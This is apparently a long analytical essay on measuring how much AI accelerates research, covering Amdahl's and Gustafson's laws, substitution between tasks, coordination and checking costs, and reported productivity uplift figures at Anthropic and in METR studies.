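The true gain lies between the two figures. Keeping the same shares of time is the best choice when σ = 1, and the uplift is then 2.83x. (The first table also contains 4.5x, for σ = 2, but there it is a gain in value. Here it compares hours of work.)

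The range between the two laws widens as AI gets faster. If coding went 100 times faster and the researcher still spent half her time on it, Amdahl's formula would give 1.98x and Gustafson's 50.5x, while the gain in value would be 10x. So the two laws alone would give only a very rough estimate of the gain.

METR (2026) describes the same three quantities as uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. A similar problem arises in measuring the cost of living. Statisticians overstate its rise if they price last year's shopping at this year's prices, because households buy less of what has become expensive, and they understate it if they use this year's shopping. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change lies between the two. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) applies this result to research by treating the hours a task takes as its price.

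### When the floor gives way

The proof depends on constant returns, meaning that doing 1.78 times as much of every kind of work is worth 1.78 times as much. For the genetics team that studies the most valuable diseases first, the extra work would be worth less than that. A weaker form of the floor still holds in that case, because the researcher can still produce the old week's results in 22.5 hours.

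Quality also has to stay the same. If checking the AI's code raised the other work from 20 hours to 25, the old mix would take 27.5 hours and the floor would fall to 1.45x. If the code were worse and nobody noticed, the hours would be the same as before, but the research would be worth less.

The researcher also has to divide her time well. Suppose she distrusts the tool and cuts coding from 20 hours to two. She then produces 0.8 times as much code and 1.9 times as much of everything else. With σ = 1, her uplift is only 1.23x. METR notes that people act on the speedups they perceive, which may be wrong, and sometimes spend time on a tool because they expect to learn from it. Incentives matter too, since employees do not always choose the work most valuable to their employer.

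In a large organisation, changing the mix of work can be difficult even when everyone knows what to change. Even the 1.78x speedup from Amdahl's law requires the researcher to move more than 15 hours a week from coding to other work. If a laboratory's programmers cannot run its experiments, faster programming may leave them with nothing useful to do until the laboratory hires or trains different people.

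The speedup on old tasks is also hard to observe, because people give AI the tasks it does well. METR criticises an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Anthropic's Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17 percent. Tamkin and McCrory assume that people use Claude for 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks five times faster. But the fivefold figure comes from requests people made, such as translating one paragraph, and may not apply to other translation work in the same category. If people mostly bring Claude new requests that it handles quickly, the gain could be much smaller than either the formula or the observed speedups suggest.

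### Work that people do only because it is cheap

Gustafson's figure can greatly exceed the true gain. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT produce literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. His eight-hour day now contains work that would once have taken almost 16 hours, so he seems twice as productive. If he produced no such reviews before, the uplift on his old tasks is 1x, meaning no gain. The true figure lies somewhere between 1x and 2x, and the two measures cannot narrow that range.

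His earlier behaviour is a better guide to how much a literature review is worth to him. He could always have spent a day on one and chose not to, so it must be worth less to him than a day of his other work. It may be worth only slightly more than the five minutes it now takes.

METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham compares the effect of AI to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. Someone who used to drive a Toyota gets a better car, but gains much less than the difference between the old prices. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would once have taken months. They think it would be wrong to conclude that his productivity rose enormously, since he had built almost no apps before.

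Work that seemed to have little value before AI can prove more valuable afterwards, though. A researcher who can produce a literature review in five minutes may discover that an experiment has already been done and save six months. When each review took her a day, she might not have known how often this happens. Her past choices reflect what she believed the reviews were worth, and new tools can change that belief.

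### Bottlenecks and habits

In an online discussion of how much Anthropic's Mythos model accelerated the company's own research, one participant argued, in line with Amdahl's law, that if the tightest bottleneck becomes four times wider, work goes only as fast as the next-tightest bottleneck allows. Another replied that some of the slow work may never have been necessary in the amount people did, and that this amount may have been worth doing only because of how fast it was relative to other work.

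That reply distinguishes two kinds of slow step. A true bottleneck requires a team to repeat the same amount of work for every further piece of progress. A habitual step made sense when something else was slow.

For example, a team might spend ten working days debating which of four designs to build, because building one takes 20. The debate takes a third of the 30 days, so Amdahl's law caps the speedup from faster building at 3x. If AI can build a design in a day, the team can skip the debate, build all four in four days and compare them on the fifth. The project then takes five days instead of 30, a 6x speedup. This exceeds the cap because the team dropped the debate, which was a habitual step.

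AI research may contain many such steps. Forethought expects abundant AI labour to design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale and stop them early wherever possible. People who have little time to watch a training run can sensibly let it finish. An AI system that watches every run could stop the hopeless ones and free their computing power for others, so more thinking would replace some computing.

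Other steps can't be replaced this way. For example, showing whether rentosertib's benefit lasts a year takes 52 weeks of treatment. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example from desk work: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A faster computer lets a team test more hypotheses, but the team still has to find ones worth testing. AI could learn to choose hypotheses too, so this may not remain human work.

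Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that every task is essential. They call tasks "weak links", because even an infinite amount of some tasks yields only a finite output if others remain limited. But they define tasks broadly, so a task can stay essential while the way it is done changes. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite.

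Much of the disagreement about substitution comes from confusing tasks with procedures. Finding out whether a compound is toxic is a task that drug developers cannot drop. Giving it to mice for six months is a procedure for doing that task, and a test on cells might one day replace it. Estimates of σ will be higher for procedures than for tasks. Someone who treats every procedure in today's projects as indispensable will underestimate the cap. The opposite mistake is to assume that current procedures will be as easy to replace as the many that people have replaced before.

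Whether small experiments can replace large ones in AI research is disputed. A University of Chicago team writing for the research group Epoch AI found that the largest advances in algorithms needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. If so, small experiments are not a full substitute. A critic replied that the three largest advances on the team's list all began at tiny scale, even if later versions came from bigger experiments.

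Forethought offers a different test. If experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed when companies could run fewer of them. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments has fallen, but progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the idea that each advance requires a fixed number of these experiments. It does not show that researchers could manage with hardly any, because they also had more computing power for small experiments over the same period.

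Substitution also becomes easier with time. Forethought cites Chad Jones's hypothesis that a sudden influx of workers adds little at first, because existing methods need machines or other inputs in fixed amounts, but that over the years people invent methods that make better use of the extra workers. A laboratory that gets a much faster coding tool, for example, will probably keep its old planning meetings at first. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. That seems plausible for software work that AI already does from start to finish, but much less plausible where new methods require new buildings or regulatory approval.

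A company could learn something about σ by recording how its researchers divide their time before and after they adopt AI. If coding became eight times faster and its share of their time fell from 50 percent to 26 percent, the formula for t would give σ = 0.5. An unchanged share would give σ = 1. The company would need both records, because a single share is easy to misread. Cunningham calculates the gain when AI makes 10 percent of the work five times faster. If the 10 percent is the share before AI, the gain is 8.7 percent with σ = 0 and 40 percent with σ = 2. If it is the share afterwards, the gain is 40 percent with σ = 0 and 8.7 percent with σ = 2.

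Cunningham also proposes experiments to find out which tasks people would give up. Researchers could say which of their tasks they would still do without AI, or an experiment could make them complete a tedious five-minute puzzle before each use of it. The tasks they dropped would be the ones worth little more than the time they take. A team could similarly test a slow step, such as its usual design review, by skipping it on a random half of its projects and seeing whether the results got worse.

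## Effects that neither law counts: better experiments, coordination and checking

Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws treat a step as an amount of work that takes a certain time. This suits computers, because a faster processor still gets the same result. In research, a well-chosen experiment can take just as long as a poor one but yield far more information, and a new method can shorten a step that used to be slow. Both effects can lift progress above Amdahl's cap. But a larger workforce has to coordinate, and someone has to check what it produces. This extra work holds progress back and can even make research slower than before, which is impossible under either formula.

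### What each experiment yields

A laboratory's yearly progress is the number of experiments it runs multiplied by their average value, and Amdahl's law accounts only for the number.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI development, that Amdahl's law leaves out the gains from better experiments. They divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, which includes interpreting the results. Suppose implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. Amdahl's law then caps the speedup at 2x, but progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments.

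For example, a team might run 20 experiments a year and spend half its time choosing them. If AI chose instantly but no better, the team could run 40. If the experiments AI chose were also three times as valuable on average, those 40 would be worth 120 of the old ones, a sixfold gain. Even if AI took as long to choose as people did, the gain would be threefold. In general, if the average experiment becomes q times as valuable, the cap on progress rises from 1/s to q/s.

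To find out how much the selection of experiments matters, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one staffed by researchers as good as a company's best researchers and the other by researchers as good as its median researcher. The median of eight answers was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better selection. Eight guesses about imaginary companies are weak evidence for any particular number, but they suggest that people in the field see large differences in judgement between colleagues who use the same computers.

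Suppose 10 percent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, and AI raises that to 20 percent. A hundred drugs then produce 20 approvals instead of 10, which doubles throughput. The latency of each drug stays the same because no trial becomes shorter.

A higher success rate may still get patients a treatment sooner if companies try one drug after another for the same disease. Finding a drug that works takes ten attempts on average when one in ten succeeds, and five when one in five does. Companies that test all their candidates at once save much less time. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished their trials to show whether AI raises the success rate.

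A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so better selection could raise approvals per trial at most tenfold in this example. Other experiments have a similar limit, because each can yield only a limited amount of information. In the earlier search for the lowest toxic dose among 1,024, testing upwards from the lowest dose would take about 512 tests on average, some fifty times as many as the ten needed when each test halves the range. Even an experimenter of unlimited intelligence who knew nothing else about the compound would need ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

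Knowing more in advance or measuring more in each test would reduce the number of tests needed. If AI could tell from the compound's structure that the answer was one of 16 particular doses, four tests would be enough. If each test had four possible outcomes instead of two, the original ten tests would fall to five. A field's potential gain from better selection therefore depends on how wasteful its present choices are and how much AI can work out without an experiment.

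Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best people can. They see no sign that returns to skill diminish sharply among top researchers, but a thousandfold improvement is a long way to extrapolate from differences between people.

Good judgement may also depend on the number of experiments. *Research is exploration* argues that people learn which experiments are worth running from experience of experiments, their own or other people's, and that extra thinking helps less and less until they get more feedback from reality. If so, a laboratory with slow experiments will also be slow to get better at choosing them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast, weighs how quickly AI's research judgement improves against how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

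AI research also includes work besides choosing and running experiments, such as cleaning data and designing evaluations. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists these tasks among others and objects that better choices of experiment will not make up for every slow activity. The multiplication works best where nearly all the slow work goes into experiments, because each experiment avoided then saves a proportional amount of time.

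### Shortening the slow step

Amdahl's cap also assumes that the slow part stays equally slow. If AI makes the slow part M times faster, the cap rises from 1/s to M/s. If slow steps take up half of a project's time, halving that time raises the cap from 2x to 4x. AlphaFold has had this effect for biologists who can use a predicted protein structure instead of growing a crystal.

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI company where AI speeds up coding about a hundredfold, so that computer experiments become the main delay in research. Like Forethought, they expect the company to use its surplus labour to run smaller experiments and to stop runs early. They add that AI agents could look for bugs before each run.

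They guess that smaller experiments would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and that reducing waste would add another factor of 1.2 to 2, for a combined speedup of 1.4x to 4x. If computer experiments originally took half of a project's time and shrank by that combined factor, the cap would rise from 2x to between 2.9x and 8x. The wide range reflects how little was known about M when they wrote in April 2025.

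Improvements can also reinforce one another. In *Zebras Hate You For No Reason*, Sachs (2017) argues that Amdahl's law makes people too pessimistic when this happens. In his example, from a computer game about a village of kittens, a building needs ten wooden beams and ten stone slabs. Each of two workers can make one beam or two slabs a minute, so together they need 7.5 minutes. If slabs become ten times faster to make, the job takes 5.25 minutes, a speedup of 1.43x. Even instant slabs would give only 1.5x, because the beams would still take five minutes.

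But the village can now put up buildings faster, and through a long chain of trades this gets it a better woodworking tool. With the tool, workers make beams 25 percent faster, and the job takes 4.25 minutes. The speedup is now 1.76x, above the old cap. Amdahl's formula was correct for the original speed of making beams, but the time saved on slabs helped the village get the tool that raised that speed.

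Sachs also imagines a company that recognises faces in photographs for its customers. One function uses 52 percent of the computing time, and the company makes it 4.3 times faster. The whole computation becomes only 1.66 times faster, and the cost per photograph falls by 26 percent. But lower prices and quicker answers attract more customers, and monthly profit rises from $81,000 to about $121,000. The company can then afford another engineer to work on the remaining 48 percent. Similarly, a laboratory could put the money it saves on data analysis toward a second microscope.

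Gains multiply, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model of science, when the output of one stage is the input of the next. In the game, a 30 percent better yield at each of four stages gives 1.3⁴, or 2.86, times as much of the final product from the same raw material. Similarly, a drug with a 50 percent chance of passing each of four tests has a 6 percent chance of passing them all. Raising the chance at each test to 65 percent raises the chance of passing all four to 18 percent.

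Speeding up one step can also improve steps that the formula treats as unchanged. Sachs considers a programmer who waits 60 seconds for a program to compile, 20 times a day. The waits add up to 4 percent of the working day, so by Amdahl's formula, removing them would make the programmer at most 1.04 times as fast. But a programmer who waits only five seconds doesn't lose their train of thought and can compile more often, and so catch mistakes sooner. The other 96 percent of the day may become more productive too.

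Rising prices and slow feedback can limit compounding. In the game, each new field costs 12 percent more than the last, so the twenty-first costs almost ten times as much as the first. In research, a laboratory might need a year-long animal study to validate each improvement to its animal studies. If each improvement makes the next study 10 percent shorter, halving the length takes seven rounds, or about five years.

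### When more workers slow the work

Under Amdahl's law, an extra processor may be useless but never does harm. In practice, extra processors sometimes reduce the amount of work a system does. The performance analyst Neil Gunther proposed a formula for this in 1993, now called the universal scalability law. In the form that Gunther sets out in *How to Quantify Scalability*, with κ for one of the coefficients, it is:

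C = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here C is the amount of work that N workers do in a given time, relative to one worker. The coefficient α represents time lost waiting for something shared, such as the only microscope or supervisor. κ represents time spent keeping every pair of workers consistent with each other. For example, when one person on a team changes how it cleans the data, everyone else who uses the data has to find out and adjust. Ten people form 45 pairs and 200 form 19,900, so the time spent on this grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

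When κ = 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and α is the serial fraction. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) treats Gustafson's scaling as another special case. The table uses α = 0.05 and compares κ = 0 (Amdahl's law) with κ = 0.0005.

| Workers (N) | Amdahl's law (κ = 0) | With κ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9x | 6.7x |
| 20 | 10.3x | 9.3x |
| 44 | 14.0x | 10.7x |
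| 100 | 16.8x | 9.2x |
| 200 | 18.3x | 6.5x |
| 1,900 | 19.8x | 1.0x |

Coordination hardly affects the output of ten workers. Output peaks when the number of workers, N, is the square root of (1 − α)/κ, which is about 44 here. Two hundred workers produce less than ten do, and 1,900 produce no more than one does.

Gunther (2017) reports measurements of memcached, a program that websites use to store data for quick access. In one version, throughput stopped rising at about half a dozen threads (streams of work running at the same time) and then fell. In the fitted model, exchanges between pairs of threads accounted for the whole loss. After the developers changed how the program organised its data, the peak moved to 40 or 50 threads. Better organisation can therefore reduce κ.

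Gunther connects the universal scalability law to Brooks's law, which Fred Brooks stated in his 1975 book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need time from the people who already know the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. Gunther's formula accounts for the growing number of conversations, but it describes a team after newcomers have settled in, so it leaves out the temporary slowdown while they are trained, which also concerned Brooks.

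AI could make coordination harder by raising each person's output. Liang models a team in which everyone works with AI agents and all the results have to fit together. The time to finish is the work per person plus a coordination cost that grows with team size. In the example without AI, the best team has 100 members and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 members and finishes in 55 units, a speedup of only 1.8x.

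Liang calls this an AI-era Brooks's law and predicts smaller teams. The numbers depend on coefficients that Liang chose for illustration, but they can show where the effect comes from. If integrating the extra output took no effort, the best team would still shrink to 32 members because there would be less work to share, and the speedup would be 3.2x. The effort of integration accounts for the rest of the fall in team size.

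AI agents also have to coordinate with one another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that Amdahl's law gave a clear upper bound on the gains from teams of language models, even though the experimenters divided the tasks in advance to keep coordination simple. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested up to nine agents and found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents.

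Adding agents can also make answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two agents answered 61 percent of abstract algebra questions correctly, four answered 73 percent and eight answered 65 percent. Accuracy still fell when the experimenters held the length of the text fixed, so they attribute the fall to coordination. But the percentages are consistent with a set of 51 questions, in which case four agents and eight differ by only four correct answers. The experiment also used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B.

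Much larger teams have since succeeded. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred Claude agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores kept rising with team size, though by less and less. If extra agents were still helping at 10,000, κ must have been below about one hundred-millionth, some 50,000 times smaller than in the table. But OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the group's size contributed. People also chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed insights between groups.

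Limiting who talks to whom is one way to keep κ low. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies another of Brooks's ideas, the surgical team, to AI agents. Each agent has a specialised role, and a coordinator collects the results. With 200 workers, using a single coordinator reduces the lines of communication from 19,900 to 199. But workers may have to queue for the coordinator, which would raise α. If α rose from 0.05 to 0.08 and κ fell to zero, 200 workers would achieve a speedup of 11.8x instead of 6.5x, and the cap would be 12.5x.

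Science as a whole mostly avoids these coordination problems by dividing into laboratories that work independently. The blog Wide Awake Developers (2018) points out that a job with no serial part is really several jobs. A thousand laboratories studying a thousand diseases hardly need to coordinate, so coordination limits the speed of one large project far more than it limits the number of projects a field can run. The laboratories do share the literature, though, and someone has to check what goes into it.

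### Checking grows with output

If each result needs the same amount of human checking, a hundred times as many results need a hundred times as much checking. The exponent a for checking in the formula from Gustafson's reply is then 1, and Amdahl's cap applies again, no matter how many new projects people take on.

Liang's novelty bottleneck models this. Besides making a task's novel decisions, a person has to divide the task into pieces, inspect the AI's output and correct its errors. Liang assumes that each of these takes effort in proportion to the number of decisions, so the total effort is also proportional to that number.

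Correction is needed because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80 percent or higher, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps. At 95 percent reliability per step the interval is four steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 223. A more reliable agent therefore needs far fewer checks, but the number of checks still grows in proportion to the length of the task.

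Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. In one set of runs, 30 percent of the decisions were novel, and the person spent 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a single decision. A more capable agent that caught most of its own errors reduced this to 0.36. Making the novel decisions accounted for 0.30 of that, so a perfect agent could not have reduced the total much further. When 80 percent of the decisions were novel, the person spent 1.99 units per decision with the weaker agent, so using the agent took more effort than it saved.

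In every set of runs, human effort grew in proportion to the size of the task. This does not show that it must do so in reality, because the program assigned a fixed average amount of human effort to each decision. Liang calls the result essentially bookkeeping and writes that the simulations do not prove the model. They show how much the effort per decision depends on novelty and reliability, given effort values that Liang chose rather than measured.

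Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if AI can learn during a task. Suppose an AI learned from each answer, so that its chance of needing help fell to a half at the second decision, a third at the third, and so on. It would ask about nine questions in 5,000 decisions, compared with 1,500 if 30 percent of decisions always needed a person. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned like this.

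Producing more research could even slow progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in July 2025 that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. They say that using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

One of their explanations is limited attention. When there are more papers than scientists can read, they turn to those that are already well known, and unusual ideas are less likely to be read. Authors then have reason to stay close to accepted ideas, especially as universities reward them for the number of papers they publish. AI could strengthen all of these effects by making papers easier to write.

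The other explanation is undetected error. Using an AI tool takes less skill than noticing when it has gone wrong, and reviewers seldom examine the code behind a paper. Narayanan and Kapoor cite errors in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which led to a clinically useful tool.

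Errors could cancel a speedup. Suppose a laboratory builds on published results, and 10 percent of them are wrong, so 90 percent of its projects have a sound basis. If AI makes each project 1.5 times faster but the share of wrong results rises to 40 percent, only 60 percent of projects have a sound basis. The laboratory then completes 1.5 times as many projects, but the number with a sound basis is unchanged, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If more than 40 percent of results were wrong, it would complete fewer sound projects than before.

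The evidence for the slowdown is less firm than the evidence for the growth in papers. Progress is hard to measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one of the measures they cite does not count AlphaFold as a breakthrough. A commenter objected that their essay describes AI like the language models of 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to were predicting much more capable systems. The mathematical results of 2026 support that objection, but they don't show whether the same will happen in fields where results are harder to check.

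Peer review was already under strain. In Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that submissions to AI-related conferences had increased tenfold since 2015 and that the volume of papers had stressed review systems "to the breaking point". They also cited a 2024 study in which researchers who adopted AI published 67 percent more papers than their peers. If every paper needs three reviews, a scientist who goes from three papers a year to five needs 15 reviews from others instead of nine. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, warned that careful human checking of AI-generated papers was creating bottlenecks and making publishing slower and more expensive.

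### When checking is cheap

The time people spend checking need not grow in proportion to output. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and a programmer can write a set of tests once and run it on every later version of a program. In Liang's formula, a task in which 30 percent of decisions are novel requires 0.37 units of human effort per decision if nothing can be checked automatically and 0.08 if everything can. Effort falls by a factor of 4.6 partly because an agent that can test its own work needs less help with the novel decisions. The coefficients are again illustrative.

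Automatic checks miss some mistakes, though. A program can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem, just as a Lean proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. When people find such a mistake in software, they can often add a test for it, so later checks are more complete.

AI can also check work that has no formal test. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to find flaws in published papers, and they have built benchmarks to encourage AI agents that can reproduce a paper's results. If one AI reviewer catches 90 percent of errors and a second independently catches 90 percent, only 1 percent get past both. But if the two are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, 10 percent get through. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the same concern about AIs that do research, which might share blind spots that a varied group of people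 would not.

Claims about the physical world are the hardest to check. An AI reviewer can find a mistake in the statistics of a mouse study within minutes, but it cannot tell from the paper alone whether the result would hold in other mice. Another laboratory has to repeat the study, and its mice will take as long to grow as the first group did.

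## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI R&D is the research and engineering that improves AI systems. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers do not have to wait for biological processes such as the growth of mice. AI companies also record the code their staff produce, the computing power they use and each new model's test scores. AI R&D is therefore the best-documented example of research that AI has partly accelerated. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. They range from less than 2x to more than 45x, mainly because they measure different things.

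### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

In April 2026, Anthropic published a staff estimate that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, raised productivity fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that outsiders could not tell what this meant. He distinguished four quantities:

- Serial labour acceleration is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it.
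- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the present ones.
- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI is a share, such as the share of lines of code that a model wrote.

For a single researcher, serial labour acceleration is the researcher uplift in the constant-elasticity formula. Current work acceleration is the scaled speedup in Gustafson's law.

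The four measures can differ widely. Take the earlier example of a researcher who spent half of a 40-hour week on coding and now codes eight times faster. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, her serial labour acceleration is 2.83x and her current work acceleration is 4.5x. If AI wrote all the code, it did 160 of the 180 hours that her new week's work would once have taken, or 89 percent, which could be misread as a ninefold speedup. The parallel figure depends on how much extra colleagues help. If pace grows with the square root of the number of people, so that four times the staff work only twice as fast, a company would need eight times the staff to match 2.83x.

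Greenblatt prefers the serial measure. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55x at Anthropic, and 1.75x for research engineering alone.

### What Anthropic has reported

The amount of code that the average Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. Kwa gives the figures for the two quarters before the essay's headline number. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports the latest figure, from Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

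| Period | Code per engineer per day, relative to before AI |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 45x |

The jump in the last row is so steep that the filing may count code or engineers differently from the essay. Claude's share of the code rose from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026 and more than 90 percent in September. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

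The fourfold estimate came from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording excludes work that people take on only because it takes less effort with AI, so the question is closer to Amdahl's fixed workload than to Gustafson's enlarged one. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

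Alongside the fourfold estimate, Anthropic said in April that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

### Felt and measured speedups

The best-known reason to distrust such surveys is a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools. Open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, a speedup of 0.84x, though the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR also gave some of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

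The developers thus overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their 4x would really be 2.8x. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same as tools improve. Part of the slowdown in the trial also came from inexperience with AI, which hardly applies at Anthropic.

The slowdown METR measured has since become a speedup. When METR later tried to measure the effect again, it could not run a proper trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI, according to Kwa. Any trial that went ahead would understate the effect, because the developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse tasks without it. In a later METR survey, a wide range of engineers and researchers put their own uplift at around 2x, but this figure is again self-reported.

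### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from the amount of code rather than from impressions. He assumed that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable.

His calculation first rules out fixed proportions (σ = 0), the assumption behind Amdahl's law. If every piece of research needed a set amount of code for each hour of other work, a researcher who got all her code instantly could at most spend her whole week on the other work, doing twice as much of it and needing twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would then be impossible unless people had no use for at least three-quarters of the new code.

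For other values of σ, Kwa asked how much faster coding must have become for people to end up with eight times as much code:

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes, although everything else in the table does. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding. They must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much in the remaining time, and the freed hours are very valuable. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly the whole week coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because people would have to code more than 23 times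 faster while spending less than a sixth of their time on it.

This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. They do not cancel for the third-quarter figure of 45, which under the same assumptions implies an uplift of 3.7x if σ is 0.5, 6.7x if it is 1 and 12.2x if it is 2. Taken at face value, the newer figure implies a larger uplift, but the size of that uplift is much less certain.

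### Code that is worth less

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code in which a mistake could ruin a large experiment, so a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. When Kwa adjusts for this, with cautious assumptions about the important code, his estimate of the uplift drops to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's 8x to 4.4x and the uplift to about 2x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it, and he has not noticed newer models being much wordier than older ones.

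Some of the new code is barely useful because it comes from "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If half of Anthropic's new code were of this kind and worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the 8x would shrink to 4.4x, the same reduction as from wordiness. Such code still has some value if people choose sensibly. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand must think the result is worth at least one hour of the code they would otherwise write by hand, which is a twenty-fifth as much per hour of work replaced.

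Every uplift in the table assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. But writing code with AI can be fun, and researchers who enjoy it may do more of it than their research needs.

The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x for the spring of 2026, but says that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

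### From faster researchers to faster progress

An uplift of 2.5x or even 4x is compatible with Anthropic's statement that progress was well short of doubled, because AI research also needs experiment compute, the computing power on which a company runs its experiments. Redwood Research's post gives a rough formula for combining the two:

pace of research = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

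If people work four times as fast and experiment compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that research accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in AI models and that the other third comes from using more computing power to train them. Faster researchers don't change that third, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. If people worked 2.83 times as fast, Kwa's figure, research would go 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times. To double overall progress, people would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

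The exponents are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in place of 0.55. With these, a 4x labour acceleration would speed up overall progress by 2.1x and 1.3x respectively. Anthropic was far more pessimistic, estimating in April that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or 40x if that uplift is taken to be the survey's 4x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate.

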